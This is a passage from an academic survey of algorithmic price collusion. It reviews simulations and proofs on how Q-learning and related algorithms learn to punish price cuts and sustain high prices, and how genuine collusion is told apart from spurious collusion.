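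The algorithms did much worse by the stricter standard of subgame perfection, which requires a best reply in all 225 states, not just the few that occur. They almost never met it. According to the appendix by Calvano and colleagues, both algorithms played best replies in no more than about 30% of the states, even in the most favourable settings. This is unsurprising, since an algorithm that learns by trial and error has little experience of states that rarely come up. But punishments take place in those states, so many of the learned punishments are not credible threats in the game theorist's sense. That may not matter to a rival facing an algorithm that has stopped learning, which will punish whether or not doing so is a best reply. It matters more if the algorithms keep learning, because they may then learn to punish less. The mistakes are fairly small, costing an average of 1.8% of discounted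 profit over all states.

### What happens after a price cut

Calvano and colleagues used an impulse-response test to find out how each algorithm would respond if the other cut its price, which can't be determined just from seeing that the firms charge high prices and play near-best replies. They took each trained pair at the prices it had settled on and forced one algorithm to charge a lower price for a single period. The other algorithm followed its learned rule throughout, and the deviating algorithm went back to its own rule in the next period.

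Take the sessions in which prices settled at 1.78, the most common outcome. Against a rival charging 1.78, the most profitable price for a single period is about 1.60, and 1.62 is one of the two nearest prices on the grid. The table shows the average prices that follow a cut to 1.62 and the profits the demand formula gives at those prices.

| Period | Deviating firm's price | Rival's price | Deviating firm's profit | Rival's profit |
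|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 (forced cut) | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 2 (both follow their rules) | 1.56 | 1.55 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

In period 1 the deviating firm gains about 0.03. In period 2 its rival lowers its price by 13%, and the deviating firm earns about 0.07 less than before it cut its price. This loss already outweighs the gain from the cut. Prices then recover gradually, and the whole episode usually lasts five to seven periods.

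A firm that cuts its price loses 3 to 4% of its discounted profits on average over the full course of the punishment. At a discount factor of 0.95, the whole stream of profits is worth 20 periods' profit, so a 3% loss comes to about 0.19, or six times what the firm gained in period 1.

The rival earns more by punishing than by holding its price. It earns 0.26 in period 2, and would have earned only about 0.20 if it had stayed at 1.78 while the other firm charged 1.56.

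Calvano and colleagues repeated the test for every possible size of price cut and found that the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. For the cut that earns the most in a single period, they report in the appendix an average of 93.6% over all sessions. Another run with the same settings, the baseline for experiments with random demand, gave 91.6%. Prices also followed a similar path when the deviating algorithm was forced to charge the competitive price for five periods.

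The size of the cut hardly affected the rival's response. From 1.78, the rival lowered its price by 12 or 13% whether the other firm had cut to 1.74 or to 1.43. Abreu's penal codes also have this property. The deviating firm then raised its price after a large cut and lowered it further after a small one, so its price ended up close to its rival's either way.

Calvano and colleagues call the second case overshooting. If a firm cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both firms charge about 1.55 in the next period, well below the initial cut. A stable system nudged from its resting point would normally drift back towards it, but here prices first move much further away. They argue that this would be hard to explain as a mechanical return to equilibrium and makes sense as part of a punishment. They add that the deviating algorithm would have no reason to lower its price again unless its rule already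 allowed for the rival's response, since the rival was still charging 1.78 in the period before.

The argument rules out a simple drift back to the old prices, but it is weaker against the possibility that the algorithms' rules set a high price in the one state the algorithms have settled on and fairly low prices nearly everywhere else. Such rules would also overshoot after a small price cut, however the low prices arose. The average rule in Calvano and colleagues' sessions that settled at 1.78 looks much like this, with a spike at that point and much lower prices elsewhere, in no recognisable pattern. Low prices in all the other states would still make a price cut unprofitable, so overshooting is better evidence of what the rules do than of why the algorithms learned them.

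Calvano and colleagues also found that harsher punishments went with higher profits. They measured harshness as the percentage by which the rival lowers its price in period 2, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the profit gain across settings. They take this as another sign of genuine collusion, but some of the correlation may come from how they measured harshness. In the detailed results, the rival's price after a cut is between about 1.5 and 1.6 almost regardless of the starting price. A drop to 1.55 is a cut of 9% from 1.70 and of 20% from 1.93, so punishments would measure as harsher when starting prices were higher, even if the punishing price never changed.

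A more direct check is to lower the discount factor, which makes future punishment matter less, and see whether prices fall. When Calvano and colleagues lowered it from 0.95 to 0.35, the average profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, not far above the 12% that rounding alone can produce. This roughly matches the theory, in which grim trigger can't sustain the monopoly price when the discount factor is below about 0.39.

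The results do not fit the theory perfectly. Profits began to fall well before the discount factor reached 0.39, and below 0.35 they rose again slightly, although even less collusion should be possible there. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the discount factor also affects how fast the algorithms learn. A lower discount factor makes the table entries smaller, so each new profit carries more weight against what was learned before, and the algorithms forget faster. This probably explains the small rise, but it also means that some of the fall in profits at lower discount factors could come from the change in learning.

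### Why the punishments end

Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger, the standard punishment in textbooks. They say this is because the algorithms explore while they learn. Sooner or later one of them picks a low price at random, and under grim trigger both would then be stuck in a price war until exploration happened to end it.

Suppose that both algorithms charge 1.93 if both did so last period and 1.47 otherwise, and that each still explores in one period out of fifty by choosing a price at random. On average, a random choice would start a price war after about 27 periods. The price war would end only when both algorithms explored in the same period and both picked 1.93, which would take about 560,000 periods on average. They would hardly ever charge the high price, so they would learn very little about its value. A rule that returns to high prices after six periods doesn't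 have this problem.

Calvano and colleagues also tried to favor grim trigger by filling the initial tables with the values that would be correct against a rival playing that strategy. The algorithms still learned punishments that lasted only 5.4 periods on average, and the profit gain fell to 72%.

In 92% of sessions, the learned rules eventually returned prices to their high long-run level from all 225 states, including states that neither firm could have brought about alone. The median return took five periods. In one session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, both firms first moved to similar low prices, and then prices climbed. Under the learned rules, prices therefore seem to record how far the punishment has progressed, which Barlo and colleagues had shown to be possible in principle.

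Abreu's stick and carrot matches the algorithms' behavior more closely than grim trigger does, but its punishment is as harsh as possible and ends abruptly. The algorithms' prices stay above the competitive price even at their lowest point and recover in steps. The price grid in the main experiment left little room for harsher punishment, so Calvano and colleagues ran a version in which the lowest price was just below cost. In that version, the rival responded to a cut by lowering its price by 11% on average, compared with 13% in the main experiment. The cut was unprofitable in 94% of sessions, and the profit gain was 61%. The algorithms apparently learn mild punishments even when harsher ones are available, and these are enough to deter a one-period cut because it gains so little.

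The pattern persisted under several other changes to the market. When the products were perfect substitutes, the profit gain was 77%, and a price cut was unprofitable in 88% of sessions. With 100 prices to choose from instead of 15, the profit gain was 70%, and punishments lasted 23 periods on average. When one firm had much lower costs than the other, the firms earned 71% of the possible gain. More firms and random entry weakened collusion further.

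### When firms take turns

In all these experiments, firms choose prices simultaneously. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, argued that competing programs are unlikely to update at the same time, and had two Q-learners take turns setting prices. The market is Maskin and Tirole's example with seven prices, and each algorithm's state is only the rival's current price. Because each price stays in force for two periods, an algorithm's update adds the profit from both periods to the value of the next state.

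Klein ran 1,000 sessions of 500,000 periods with a discount factor of 0.95. In 667 of them, the two algorithms ended up with rules that were best replies to each other, and the market price was constant. In 241 of these, the price was 1/2, which maximises joint profit. The remaining 333 sessions generally ended in cycles, with prices falling step by step and then jumping back up.

Klein classifies all 667 sessions as collusive equilibria because the firms earned more than they would in the most competitive price cycle, where each earns about 0.061 per period. This benchmark is not very demanding, since each firm would earn 0.069 even at a constant price of 1/6, the lowest price above cost. But most sessions ended with profits at or just below the joint maximum of 0.125 per firm, so the choice of benchmark makes little difference to the overall picture.

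To look for punishments, Klein forced one firm to cut its price in the 241 sessions that had settled at 1/2. The rival undercut it, prices spiralled down, and the deviating firm lost more from the price war than it had gained from the cut. After a few periods, the price in each session jumped straight back to 1/2. The jumps came at different times in different sessions, so the average price across sessions recovered gradually.

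Klein selected these 241 sessions because their rules are best replies to each other. No deviation can be profitable against such a rule, so the test could not have found a profitable one. It does show how the algorithms respond to a deviation. Calvano and colleagues ran their test on all sessions, including the half without mutual best replies, so their 95% is a real finding.

The response is also weaker evidence of punishment than it would be with simultaneous prices, because undercutting the rival is immediately profitable in Maskin and Tirole's market. Klein nevertheless calls the learned rules reward-punishment strategies, because they have that effect. This seems right under Harrington's definition, which depends on whether a firm would lose by cutting its price. But the immediate profit means that the algorithms could have learned these rules by a simpler route than they would need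 with simultaneous prices.

When Klein gave the algorithms 25 prices to choose from instead of seven, constant prices became rare. Most sessions ended in a cycle in which the same firm always made the costly jump back to a high price. That firm earned less than its rival, whose profit was often around the level of perfect collusion. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but in nearly every session at least one algorithm was not playing a best reply to the other. Klein's fixed-price collusion therefore depends on a coarse set of prices, unlike Calvano and colleagues' result.

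Real firms probably fall somewhere between strict alternation and simultaneous pricing. Conjeaud and colleagues cover the range with a single parameter, the probability that when one firm changes its price, the other changes its price at the same time. They also improved the impulse-response test by adding untrained algorithms as a control group and looking for a pattern that only the trained ones share. The control group is needed because an untrained algorithm also changes its price after a rival's cut, since its table contains different numbers in different rows.

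Algorithms that could see the rival's current price learned to punish price cuts whether or not the firms changed prices at the same time. Algorithms that saw only the rival's average price since their own last change colluded only when the firms' updates were mostly simultaneous. What an algorithm can observe therefore seems to matter more for learned punishments than the exact timing of price changes. A short price cut is easy to see in the current price but may barely change an average.

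### Genuine and spurious collusion

By 2022 other researchers had found Q-learners charging high prices in markets where punishment was impossible. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found this with algorithms that had no memory and with algorithms that gave no weight to future profit. The high prices in the 2020 experiments might therefore have had the same cause, with the punishments being incidental. Calvano and colleagues responded in 2023 with a test to distinguish genuine collusion, which depends on the threat of retaliation, from spurious collusion.

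They suspected that the difference came from how the algorithms explore. Their own algorithms explored at random, while those of Asker and colleagues used optimistic initialisation, which means that every entry in the table starts out far too high. The algorithm always charges the price with the highest entry, and lowers that entry when the price earns less than predicted. It then switches to whichever price now has the highest entry, and continues until its estimates are realistic. This makes it try many prices without any random choices, but once it has settled on a price, nothing prompts it to check the others again.

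To compare the two methods, Calvano and colleagues used a simpler market, similar to the one in which Asker and colleagues had found high prices. The products are identical and cost 1 to make, and customers buy from the cheaper firm at any price up to 2, so the monopoly price is 2. On their grid of 15 prices, the competitive price is about 1.07, one step above cost. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting.

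Without memory, the algorithms that explored at random almost always ended at 1.07, and never more than one step above it. Those with optimistic tables ended well above cost. Optimistic tables again led to high prices, and random exploration to competitive ones, when the algorithms had a one-period memory but a discount factor near zero. These algorithms could punish, but they gave almost no weight to the future profits they would lose by being punished. As the discount factor rose, the prices set by the randomly exploring algorithms rose too, until the firms were earning more than 80% of monopoly profits.

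The impulse-response test gave matching results. Punishments supported the high prices that came from random exploration, but not those that came from optimistic tables when the algorithms had no memory or a discount factor near zero.

On this basis, Calvano and colleagues classify their 2020 result as genuine collusion. The algorithms in that experiment explored at random, remembered the last period and gave weight to future profits. Algorithms of this kind price competitively when either the memory or the weight on future profits is removed. Calvano and colleagues had also found a profit gain of only 18.5% without memory in the 2020 market. These results are better evidence than the price path after a forced cut, because they show what happens to prices when punishment becomes impossible or pointless. Some doubt remains because both changes also affect learning. An algorithm without memory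 has 15 entries to learn instead of 3,375, so it may price competitively because its task is easier.

Some cases remain hard to classify under the 2023 test. In one of the 2020 experiments, which used algorithms with memory and a discount factor of 0.95, Calvano and colleagues switched off random exploration and used optimistic initialisation. They started every table entry at 10, well above the value of permanent monopoly profits. The profit gain was 98%, the highest in any of their experiments, and a price cut was unprofitable in 95% of sessions. By the group's definition this is genuine collusion. But their later results suggest that optimistic initialisation leads to high prices even when punishment is pointless, so prices might have been just as high without the punishments. The impulse-response test can show whether a price cut would be unprofitable, but not whether punishment is the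 reason that prices rose.

In the same article, Calvano and colleagues respond to an objection by Epivent and Lambin, who observed that the algorithms from 2020 punish price increases as well as price cuts. They reply that this is still genuine collusion, since grim trigger also punishes departures from the agreed price in either direction. They admit it is puzzling that algorithms learn this by trial and error. A firm that raises its price alone loses customers anyway, so punishment isn't needed to deter it.

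They also point to faster algorithms as a way to avoid spurious collusion, and cite early work by Kevin Michael Frick as showing that such algorithms can learn to collude genuinely. The 2020 experiment's slowness is a weakness. It took more than 1.5 million periods on average in its main setting, or about 170 years if firms change prices once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses algorithms in which one neural network estimates the value of prices and another chooses them. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so the algorithms can learn from far fewer periods. They play the standard test market with a one-period memory and train for 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly prices.

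The results support the view only in part. The average profit gain was about 30%, with a range from 10% to 60%, while firms that pick prices at random would get about 40%. Frick forced one algorithm at a time to make the most profitable one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases, compared with over 90% for Q-learning, and in that 36% the rival's response looked like a punishment. In the other cases, the gain from cutting was typically hundredths of a percent of discounted profits, so a firm would have had little reason to cut its price.

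An unprofitable price cut is not enough to identify collusion. In Frick's study, 41% of price cuts were unprofitable after 10,000 periods of training, when prices were still close to the competitive level. This was a larger share than at the end of training. Near the competitive price, a firm gains almost nothing by changing its price, so even a slight response from the rival can make a cut unprofitable.

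## How punishment can be learned by trial and error

The impulse-response tests show how algorithms respond to a price cut after training, but not how they learned to respond that way. This is hard to explain because each firm's half of the strategy depends on the other's. An algorithm lowers its estimate of the value of a price cut only if low prices tend to follow the cut, so its rival must already be retaliating. The rival retaliates only if its own table happens to rank low prices highest after a cut. The tables in the standard test market are far too large to follow by hand, but in the prisoner's dilemma with a one-period memory, each table has only eight entries.

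### From mutual defection to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues study self-play, in which an algorithm plays against a copy of itself and both use the same Q-table. Three rules are self-consistent in this setting: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. A rule is self-consistent if the payoffs from following it agree with the Q-table that produces it. Learning could end at any of the three. Bertrand and colleagues prove that from some starting tables, an algorithm that always defects will move to win-stay, lose-shift.

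In their experiments, mutual cooperation pays 3.6 and mutual defection 2. A lone defector gets 3.8 and a lone cooperator 1.8. The discount factor is 0.6 and the learning rate is usually 0.1. The simplest version of the theorem has no exploration. Both players have just defected, and the starting table favours defection in every state. Write $Q(DD,C)$ for the estimated value of cooperating after mutual defection, and so on. The theorem assumes that

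$$\frac{r_{DD}}{1-\delta} < Q(DD,C) < \frac{r_{DD}+\delta r_{CC}}{1-\delta^2} < Q(CC,C) < \frac{r_{CC}}{1-\delta},$$

and that $Q(DD,D)$ starts below $Q(CC,C)$. With these payoffs, the three fractions are 5, 6.5 and 9. Permanent mutual defection is worth 5 and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 9. The middle value is what the players get if they defect together, cooperate together, and keep alternating.

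The table below follows one path from invented starting values that meet these conditions.

| Last round | Action now | Start | After round 15 | After round 21 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | Cooperate | 6.10 | 6.10 | 6.69 | 6.83 |
| DD | Defect | 7.00 | 6.08 | 6.08 | 6.08 |
| CC | Cooperate | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 9.00 |
| CC | Defect | 8.00 | 8.00 | 7.44 | 7.44 |
| CD or DC | Cooperate | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
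| CD or DC | Defect | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

For 15 rounds both players defect and earn 2, which pulls the estimate for defecting down towards 5. Once it drops below the 6.10 for cooperating, both players cooperate in round 16. They are now in the CC state, where defecting still has the higher estimate, so they both defect again in round 17. They alternate like this for a few rounds. Cooperating after mutual defection earns 3.6, so its estimate rises. Defecting after mutual cooperation earns only 2, because the copy defects at the same time, so its estimate falls. After round 21 it is below the 7.50 for cooperating, and both players cooperate from round 22 onwards.

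The final rule is win-stay, lose-shift, and its punishment would deter defection. A player who defected alone would get 3.8, then 2 in the punishment round, and then 3.6 in every later round. Discounted to the round of the defection, these payoffs are worth 8.24, less than the 9 from continuing to cooperate.

But the algorithm did not learn this punishment. Two copies that don't explore always make the same choice, so the CD and DC states never occur and the last two rows of the table never change. The rule defects in those states only because the table started that way. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation also fell because the other copy defected in the same round, not because it retaliated afterward.

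The payoff from defecting alone therefore plays no part in this path. If it were 5 instead of 3.8, the players would learn the same rule in the same number of rounds, even though a lone defection would now be worth 9.44 and cooperation still only 9. Bertrand and colleagues rule out such payoffs by assuming that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium. If it weren't, players who didn't explore would not find that out as they learned.

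Whether the players learn win-stay, lose-shift depends on the starting values. If $Q(DD,C)$ is below 5, the players defect forever, because the estimate for defecting never falls far enough for them to try cooperating. If $Q(CC,C)$ is below 6.5, the alternation may never turn into steady cooperation. In the runs that Bertrand and colleagues show, breaking one of the conditions was enough to keep the players from learning the strategy. A larger reward for mutual cooperation speeds up the process.

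These starting values are optimistic, and the 2023 experiments by Calvano and colleagues showed that optimistic tables can lead to high prices even when punishment is pointless. Such values are not unusual, though. Bertrand and colleagues suggest starting from the table that an algorithm would learn while both players choose at random. This table resembles the starting table in the 2020 pricing experiments, and it is optimistic because a random opponent cooperates half the time. With the payoffs above, its value in every state is 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating, which violates the theorem's conditions. Working through the updates still leads to win-stay, lose-shift after nine rounds, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

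### Adding exploration

A second theorem covers algorithms that sometimes choose at random. Bertrand and colleagues show that if the learning rate and the amount of exploration are both small enough, the algorithm follows nearly the same path with high probability. More precisely, the theorem guarantees that it reaches either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating rule that comes before it. The proof bounds how many random choices occur and how far each can move an entry. There are too few random choices to overturn the original preference for defecting after mismatched choices, and in this proof the algorithm doesn't learn to punish from exploration.

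Simulations partly agree with the theorem. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning rate and exploration, and cooperation was more likely when both were small. With 20% exploration, the players never learned to cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues say this is because win-stay, lose-shift is no longer stable with so much random play. But by the formulas in their appendix, it should remain self-consistent up to about 26% exploration for these payoffs, so noise in learning is probably part of the reason. The theorem covers a very different situation from the pricing experiments, in which algorithms begin by choosing almost entirely at random.

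The experiment with deep Q-learning is better evidence that an algorithm can learn the punishment itself. Deep Q-learning estimates the value of each action with a neural network, here a small one, instead of a table. The network first trained against a random opponent, which taught it to defect in every state. It then played itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%. It first learned to cooperate after mismatched choices, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. It began defecting again after mismatched choices only at around iteration 6,000, completing the win-stay, lose-shift strategy. Unlike the algorithm in the theorem, the network had stopped defecting after mismatched choices and then relearned it, so the punishment can't be a leftover from the start. The experiment consisted of only five runs, all in self-play.

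### Two tables instead of one

Self-play makes learning easier because the players share a table and so always switch actions together. Suppose each player has its own table, and both start as in the example above, except that the second player's estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is 6.00 rather than 6.10. In round 16 the first player cooperates alone. It earns 1.8, and its estimate for cooperating falls to 6.09. The second player earns 3.8, and its estimate for defecting rises from 6.08 to 6.28. Both defect in the next round because their choices differed, and then the first player cooperates alone again. Its estimate for cooperating falls to 6.07, below its estimate for defecting, so it goes back to defecting. The second player is now further from cooperating than before. The two might later try cooperating in the same round, but nothing in the update rule makes this happen.

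Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, calls such a situation a Q-trap. Compte's algorithms have no memory, but they too must begin cooperating at the same time. They can cooperate for a long time if the payoffs and starting values are favourable. If they start in mutual defection, they may take very long to escape, because both have to experiment at once. Random payoff shocks make cooperation harder to maintain. Shocks that hit each player separately also make a trap harder to escape, because they make the two players' estimates diverge.

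Compte then lets each player add a fixed bias to its estimates. The player chooses the action with the highest $Q(a) + b\,G(a)$, where $G$ ranks the actions, for example by how cooperative they are, and $b$ is the strength of the bias. A moderate bias towards cooperation can benefit the player who adopts it, because the players then fall into traps less often and leave them sooner. A very strong bias hurts the player, because an unbiased opponent eventually learns that it can defect without being punished. When each player chooses the bias that is best for itself, the outcome can be much more cooperative than with ordinary Q-learning. This also happens in the pricing market of Calvano and colleagues, even though none of the algorithms can base its price on a rival's last price. A firm that tunes its software for profit could therefore make the market less competitive without programming a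 punishment.

Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not carry over to separate tables. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners still cooperate most of the time. Those learners keep switching between strategies but mostly play win-stay, lose-shift. The coordination problem evidently does not prevent cooperation, but a proof would have to describe how much time the learners spend on each strategy, which is considerably harder.

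### Locking in a high price

Chica and colleagues replace self-play with any number of firms, each with its own table, and allow any finite set of prices instead of two actions. Memory is still limited to one period. Until a deadline, the firms explore by a softmax rule, which chooses price $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$. A high temperature $\beta$ makes all prices almost equally likely. After the deadline, each firm always charges the price with the highest estimate.

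Suppose every firm earns a higher profit $\pi^C$ when all of them charge a price $p^C$ above the competitive price. Once exploration ends, the firms charge $p^C$ forever if two conditions hold for each firm. First, its estimate for $p^C$ must be the highest both in the state where exploration ended and in the state where everyone charged $p^C$. Second, in the state where everyone charged $p^C$, its estimate for any other price must not exceed $\pi^C/(1-\delta)$, the value of charging $p^C$ forever. The second condition is needed because the estimate for $p^C$ keeps moving towards $\pi^C/(1-\delta)$ as the firms go on charging it, and could eventually fall below an estimate that exceeds this value.

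Both conditions concern the estimates in the table, which may differ from what a price cut would really earn. The estimate for undercutting may be low because the firm tried it many times and low prices followed, or because the firm never tried it. After exploration ends, the firms stop updating the estimates for prices they don't charge in this state, so any mistake in those estimates is permanent.

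To show that the conditions can arise, Chica and colleagues start every entry at zero and follow a single path, on which all the firms happen to choose $p^C$ in every period of exploration. With $n$ firms and $m+1$ prices, the probability of lock-in is at least a product that has one factor for each firm $i$ in each exploration period $t$. That factor is

$$\frac{1}{1+m\exp(-y_{it}/\beta_t)},$$

where $y_{it}$ is a lower bound on what the firm has learned about the value of $p^C$ by then. The bound is higher when there is less exploration, faster learning or more profit at $p^C$. It is very small in any case. The first two periods alone limit it to $(m+1)^{-2n}$, which is one in 50,625 for two firms with 15 prices. They also prove a version with random starting tables, whose bound for the same market is below $10^{-500}$. That version requires the learning rates to add up to less than 1/4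 over the whole exploration phase. At the rate of 0.15 that Calvano and colleagues used, two periods are already too many.

These numbers are lower bounds on how often lock-in happens rather than estimates, because each counts only a few of the ways to get there. They prove that lock-in can happen without any punishment, since no firm on this path ever tries to undercut. Chica and colleagues compare the result to Rothschild's 1974 finding that a single seller who experiments optimally may still settle on the wrong price. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance during exploration decides which price the firms settle on.

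Punishment enters only when Chica and colleagues describe what the rest of the table might look like at the deadline. They work out three cases:

- In naive collusion, $p^C$ has the highest estimate in every state. The firms would go on charging it after a price cut, so cutting would pay unless $p^C$ is already an equilibrium of the one-period game.
- With grim trigger, the competitive price has the highest estimate in every state except the one where everyone charged $p^C$.
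- In the increasing-price case, a deviation sends all the firms to the competitive price, after which they climb back to $p^C$ in steps.

The last case looks most like the price paths in the experiments. But for grim trigger and for increasing prices, Chica and colleagues assume that the table has the required form and do not show that learning produces it. Learning does not produce it on their all-zero path, because the firms never visit most of the states where punishment would occur. Chica and colleagues add that long exploration changes the meaning of the second condition. Once the firms have revised their estimates of price cuts many times, a low estimate reflects learned punishment rather than ignorance. The 2020 experiments, in which the firms visit each cell about 20 times through random choices, fit this description better than the all-zero path does.

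### Which strategies learning can preserve

Once algorithms have found a punishment strategy, they must also keep playing it as they continue to learn. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that many such strategies persist. The result covers strict subgame-perfect equilibria, in which any player who deviates after any history does strictly worse. If separate Q-learners start with Q-tables close enough to such an equilibrium and use small enough learning rates that decline over time, they keep playing its strategies with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

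Combined with the folk theorem for finite memory, this means that patient Q-learners that remember enough periods can maintain almost any average payoffs above the minimax level. The result does not show how the algorithms would get near such an equilibrium. Always defecting is also a strict equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and learning preserves it too. The theorem does not cover most of the punishments in the pricing experiments, because those rules were almost never subgame perfect.

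Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, gets further in determining which equilibrium the algorithms reach. Possnig studies actor-critic algorithms, which keep a rule for choosing actions separate from the estimate of how well that rule performs. As the updates get smaller, the rule's path comes to resemble the solution of a differential equation. The algorithms can settle at a stable point of this equation, to which nearby paths return, but not at an unstable one.

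The firms in this model choose quantities, and the market price depends partly on chance, much as in Green and Porter's model. Algorithms that observe only last period's price can learn the competitive outcome if each firm's best output does not respond too strongly to its rivals' output. Possnig then constructs a state that has two possible values and changes depending on what the firms did. With this state, the competitive outcome can become unstable even though the firms and the market are the same. When it does, the algorithms never settle there, and under further conditions they reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability. In that equilibrium, they restrict output in one state and greatly increase it in the other, which is a version of Abreu's stick-and-carrot strategy. In a simulation, algorithms that started near the competitive outcome ended up near the collusive one.

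This result is the strongest of these proofs for the view that algorithms learn to punish, because it covers both the escape from competition and the punishment. However, it depends on a state that Possnig designed for the purpose, so it shows that the choice of state can be decisive, but not that last period's prices would be enough. *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) extends the analysis to firms that set prices and again finds that the outcome depends on the state and the market together.

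None of these proofs follows two separate Q-learners with 15 prices from an uninformed start, through heavy exploration, to a punishment that deters undercutting. The pricing experiments study this case, and the evidence for it still comes from simulation. Bertrand and colleagues prove a complete path to a punishment strategy, but only for an algorithm that plays against a copy of itself, has two actions and remembers one round. Chica and colleagues study the same kind of market as the experiments, but the path they can prove doesn't include punishment.

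### What fixed pairs learn

Kasberger and colleagues ran such simulations in the prisoner's dilemma, where the learned strategies are simple enough to identify. Their twelve treatments combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors (0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95). Each algorithm had its own table, used Calvano and colleagues' standard settings, and kept the same partner throughout training. For comparison, people played the same games in a laboratory, some in earlier studies and some in new sessions. For these players, the discount factor was the probability that another round would follow.

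People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve treatments, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in every treatment except the one with a reward of 32 and a discount factor of 0.50. At low rewards and discount factors, the algorithms never cooperated, while people occasionally did. Algorithms that explored more cooperated more, and surpassed people when both the reward and the discount factor were very high. Q-learning's success at cooperating therefore depends on how much the algorithms explore and how profitable cooperation is, so the high prices in the 2020 experiments do not mean that it is unusually good at cooperating.

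People and algorithms also punished differently. When people cooperated, they mostly played tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The algorithms also played tit-for-tat, and they often played win-stay, lose-shift, which people rarely use. They hardly ever played grim trigger, except when partners changed during training, where it became common. Tit-for-tat is not self-consistent in self-play, so the algorithms' use of it is another sign that results for identical copies do not transfer directly to separate learners.

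A lone defection is unprofitable against tit-for-tat in ten of the twelve treatments, and against win-stay, lose-shift in seven. When the algorithms learned one of these rules in a treatment where it makes defection unprofitable, they found an effective punishment without sharing a table.

The algorithms also learned a rule that cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two players who follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Kasberger and colleagues call it win-shift, lose-shift and describe it as previously undocumented, but the algorithm in Bertrand and colleagues' theorem learns the same rule before it reaches win-stay, lose-shift. Some of the pairs that ended with win-shift, lose-shift may therefore have stopped learning before they reached win-stay, lose-shift.

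This rule contains no punishment. If one player defects in a round when both were due to cooperate, it gets 50 instead of the reward, and both players defect in the next round, as they would have done anyway. The defector loses nothing afterwards, whatever the discount factor. Two algorithms that remember the last round perfectly can therefore cooperate half the time only because neither has learned that defecting would earn more.

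## High prices without memory or threats

Two algorithms can keep cooperating without memory if neither has learned that defecting is more profitable. Waltman and Kaymak found this in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008), twelve years before Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiments. In their market, firms choose how much to produce, the price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 4. Two competing firms would together produce 24 units and earn 288, while a monopolist would produce 18 units and earn 324.

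The firms choose almost at random at first and explore less and less over a million periods. Waltman's *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* gives the full results. The table compares firms that have no memory and ignore future profits with firms that remember last period's output and have a discount factor of 0.9. All the firms have a learning rate of 0.5.

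| Firms | Competitive output | Output without memory | Output with memory and foresight | Profit gain without memory | Profit gain with memory and foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 19.6 | 74% | 83% |
| 3 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 80% | 76% |
| 4 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 81% | 60% |
| 5 | 30.0 | 22.2 | 23.6 | 84% | 64% |
| 6 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 21.9 | 83% | 79% |

The memoryless firms earn 74 to 84% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring. Calvano and colleagues point out that such firms cut output even more than firms with memory and foresight, but this holds only with four or five firms. With three firms there is no difference, and with two or six, the firms with memory produce less.

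The comparison is also a poor test of memory, because a memoryless firm has only 41 numbers to learn, one for each output level. A firm with memory and one rival has 68,921 to learn, so in a million periods it updates each one about 15 times on average. With five rivals, the average is about three.

Waltman and Kaymak explain the collusion with a smaller market, in which two firms choose between the competitive output and a lower one. Suppose these outputs are 12 and 10. Each firm earns 144 if both produce 12, and 160 if both produce 10. If they choose differently, the larger producer earns 168 and the smaller one 140. The firms explore by the softmax rule, so they are less likely to try an output the further its estimated value is below that of the best one.

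When both firms produce 10, their estimates for producing 12 are usually about 16 lower than for producing 10. One firm can end the collusion by experimenting, which has a probability close to $e^{-16/\beta}$ at a low temperature $\beta$. When both produce 12, their estimates for producing 10 are usually no more than 4 lower than for producing 12. Collusion then starts if both experiment in the same period, which has a probability of about $e^{-4/\beta} \times e^{-4/\beta} = e^{-8/\beta}$. At a temperature of 1, collusion is about 3,000 times as likely to start this way as it is to end through one firm's experiment. Waltman proves that the share of time the firms spend colluding approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero, provided the learning rate is high enough (above 0.2 in this example).

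The result depends on the exploration rule. If each firm experimented with a small fixed probability $\varepsilon$, collusion would end after one experiment (probability about $\varepsilon$) but start only after two simultaneous experiments (probability about $\varepsilon^2$). Collusion would then be the less stable outcome. In Waltman and Kaymak's simulations, firms with a fixed probability of experimenting did spend most of their time at the competitive output.

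### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza nevertheless found long periods of cooperation between memoryless algorithms with a fixed exploration rate. Each player has two dollars and can keep them or put them into a shared pool, which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. A player always earns more by keeping the money. With 10% exploration, the algorithms learned to keep it only when $g$ was low. At higher values they cooperated most of the time, with irregular spells of defection. Banchio and Mantegazza call the cause spontaneous coupling, meaning that the algorithms' estimates come to move together even though each explores independently.

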